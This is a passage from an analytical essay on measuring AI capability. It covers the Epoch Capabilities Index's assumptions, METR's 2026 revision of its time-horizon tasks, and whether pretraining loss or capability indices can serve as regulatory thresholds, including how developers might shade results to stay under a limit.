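*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies the two models as the leaders on the index. The 11 November 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports a record value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

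### One dimension and no term for the protocol

The formula assumes that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but defend it as a simple starting point that works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse.

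Recent model rankings also depend on the subject tested. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164. On a version of the index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

The formula also has no term for the protocol. This is harmless if every model was tested on a given benchmark under the same protocol, or if changing the protocol shifts every model equally and the evaluator corrects for it. A harsh protocol then only makes the benchmark look more difficult. But capability estimates can be wrong when models are tested on the same benchmark under different protocols without such a correction. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a scaffold that raises one model's score from 50 to 73 percent has the same effect as half a unit of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that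 the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The model's other scores would reduce the error, but a model may have only four.

Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. A surprisingly high coding score could therefore come from the model's specialisation or from a scaffold that suits it. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would need scores for the same model on the same benchmark under several protocols, and keeping only the highest score discards that information.

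The ECI scale may also be unevenly spaced. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. School testing offers some support for his doubt. Moses describes scales that join tests for successive school years, much as the ECI joins benchmarks of increasing difficulty. On some of these scales, weak pupils appeared to catch up with strong ones, but on scales built by other methods they did not.

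Estimates of AI progress also depend on the scale. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both scales show an acceleration, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

### METR changes its instrument

METR replaced its first set of time-horizon tasks with version 1.1 in January 2026. METR left 102 tasks unchanged, revised 53, removed 15 and added 73. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Its comparison gives 50 percent horizons on both versions for seven models, in minutes of human working time:

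| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All seven models rank in the same order under both versions, so a conversion that preserves order is possible. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor would not work, because the weakest models' horizons fell and the stronger models' rose. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons fits better, but it converts Opus 4.5's 289 minutes to about 440 (the measured value was 320) and GPT-5's 138 minutes to about 170 (the measured value was 214). Both errors are within METR's uncertainty, and its interval for Opus 4.5 on the new version runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

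METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. When it ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, METR tested three models in both, and each model's two horizons were very similar.

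Progress since 2023 looks faster on the new version. Horizons doubled every 131 days on version 1.1, compared with every 165 days on the first version, though the two trends include somewhat different models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better set. Version 1.1 is also more reliable, with an upper limit for Opus 4.5 of 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times on the first version.

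For its trend since 2019, METR combined new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. This treats the old horizons as if they were on the new scale. If the early models' horizons would have fallen on that scale, as those of the two GPT-4 versions did, the combined trend understates the growth. METR could check part of the change by recalculating horizons from the 102 unchanged tasks alone, much as exam boards compare two editions of a test using the questions they share.

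Analysis choices can also change the scale even when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had affected earlier models less. The January figures above include that mistake.

### What a policy threshold needs

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. This kind of test needs no scaffold or tools, so it avoids many of the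 choices in an ordinary protocol.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure through their choice of training or test format, and a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary also reproduces some of the evidence:

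| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but trails o3 by 12 points on the index, so no conversion that preserves order can turn one measure into the other. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Anthropic uses Ho and colleagues' method with its own mix of internal and external benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so a score of 149 on its index is not equivalent to 149 on Epoch AI's.

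Loss figures from different developers aren't on one scale either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the shapes can mislead, because some text is unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. If that minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of what remained.

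In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would be good but other proposals would be better. They point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would make it look less capable than it is.

Kaplan favours several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than a single number for every danger. Hong's results illustrate the problem with a single number, since neither of the two models with the highest ECI scores met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

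Some rules need a better scale than others. A rule to stop at 175 points requires only that the scale rank models near 175 correctly. A rule that limits gains to 10 points a year also requires equal units and a reliable way to detect changes in the rate of progress. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported a change in 38 percent of cases where there was none.

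Either rule needs a fixed scale. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and *The Epoch Brief* later gave it 169, so a model could cross a threshold of 168 because somebody recalculated the index. Regulators could freeze the benchmarks and calculations for a stated period, then publish the error in the link to each new version. They would also need a rule for models whose uncertainty interval includes the threshold. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, which would include a threshold of 155.

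A threshold also changes developers' incentives. They now gain from high scores, so they have reason to find good settings. A developer trying to stay below a limit would have reason to publish fewer results or use a scaffold that suits its model badly, and taking the highest published score would no longer correct for this. The National Research Council's warning about consequences applies here, because a link estimated while developers wanted high scores may not hold once they want low ones. Regulators would need independent evaluators to run the tests, search for good protocols, and re-estimate the links after the rule took effect.
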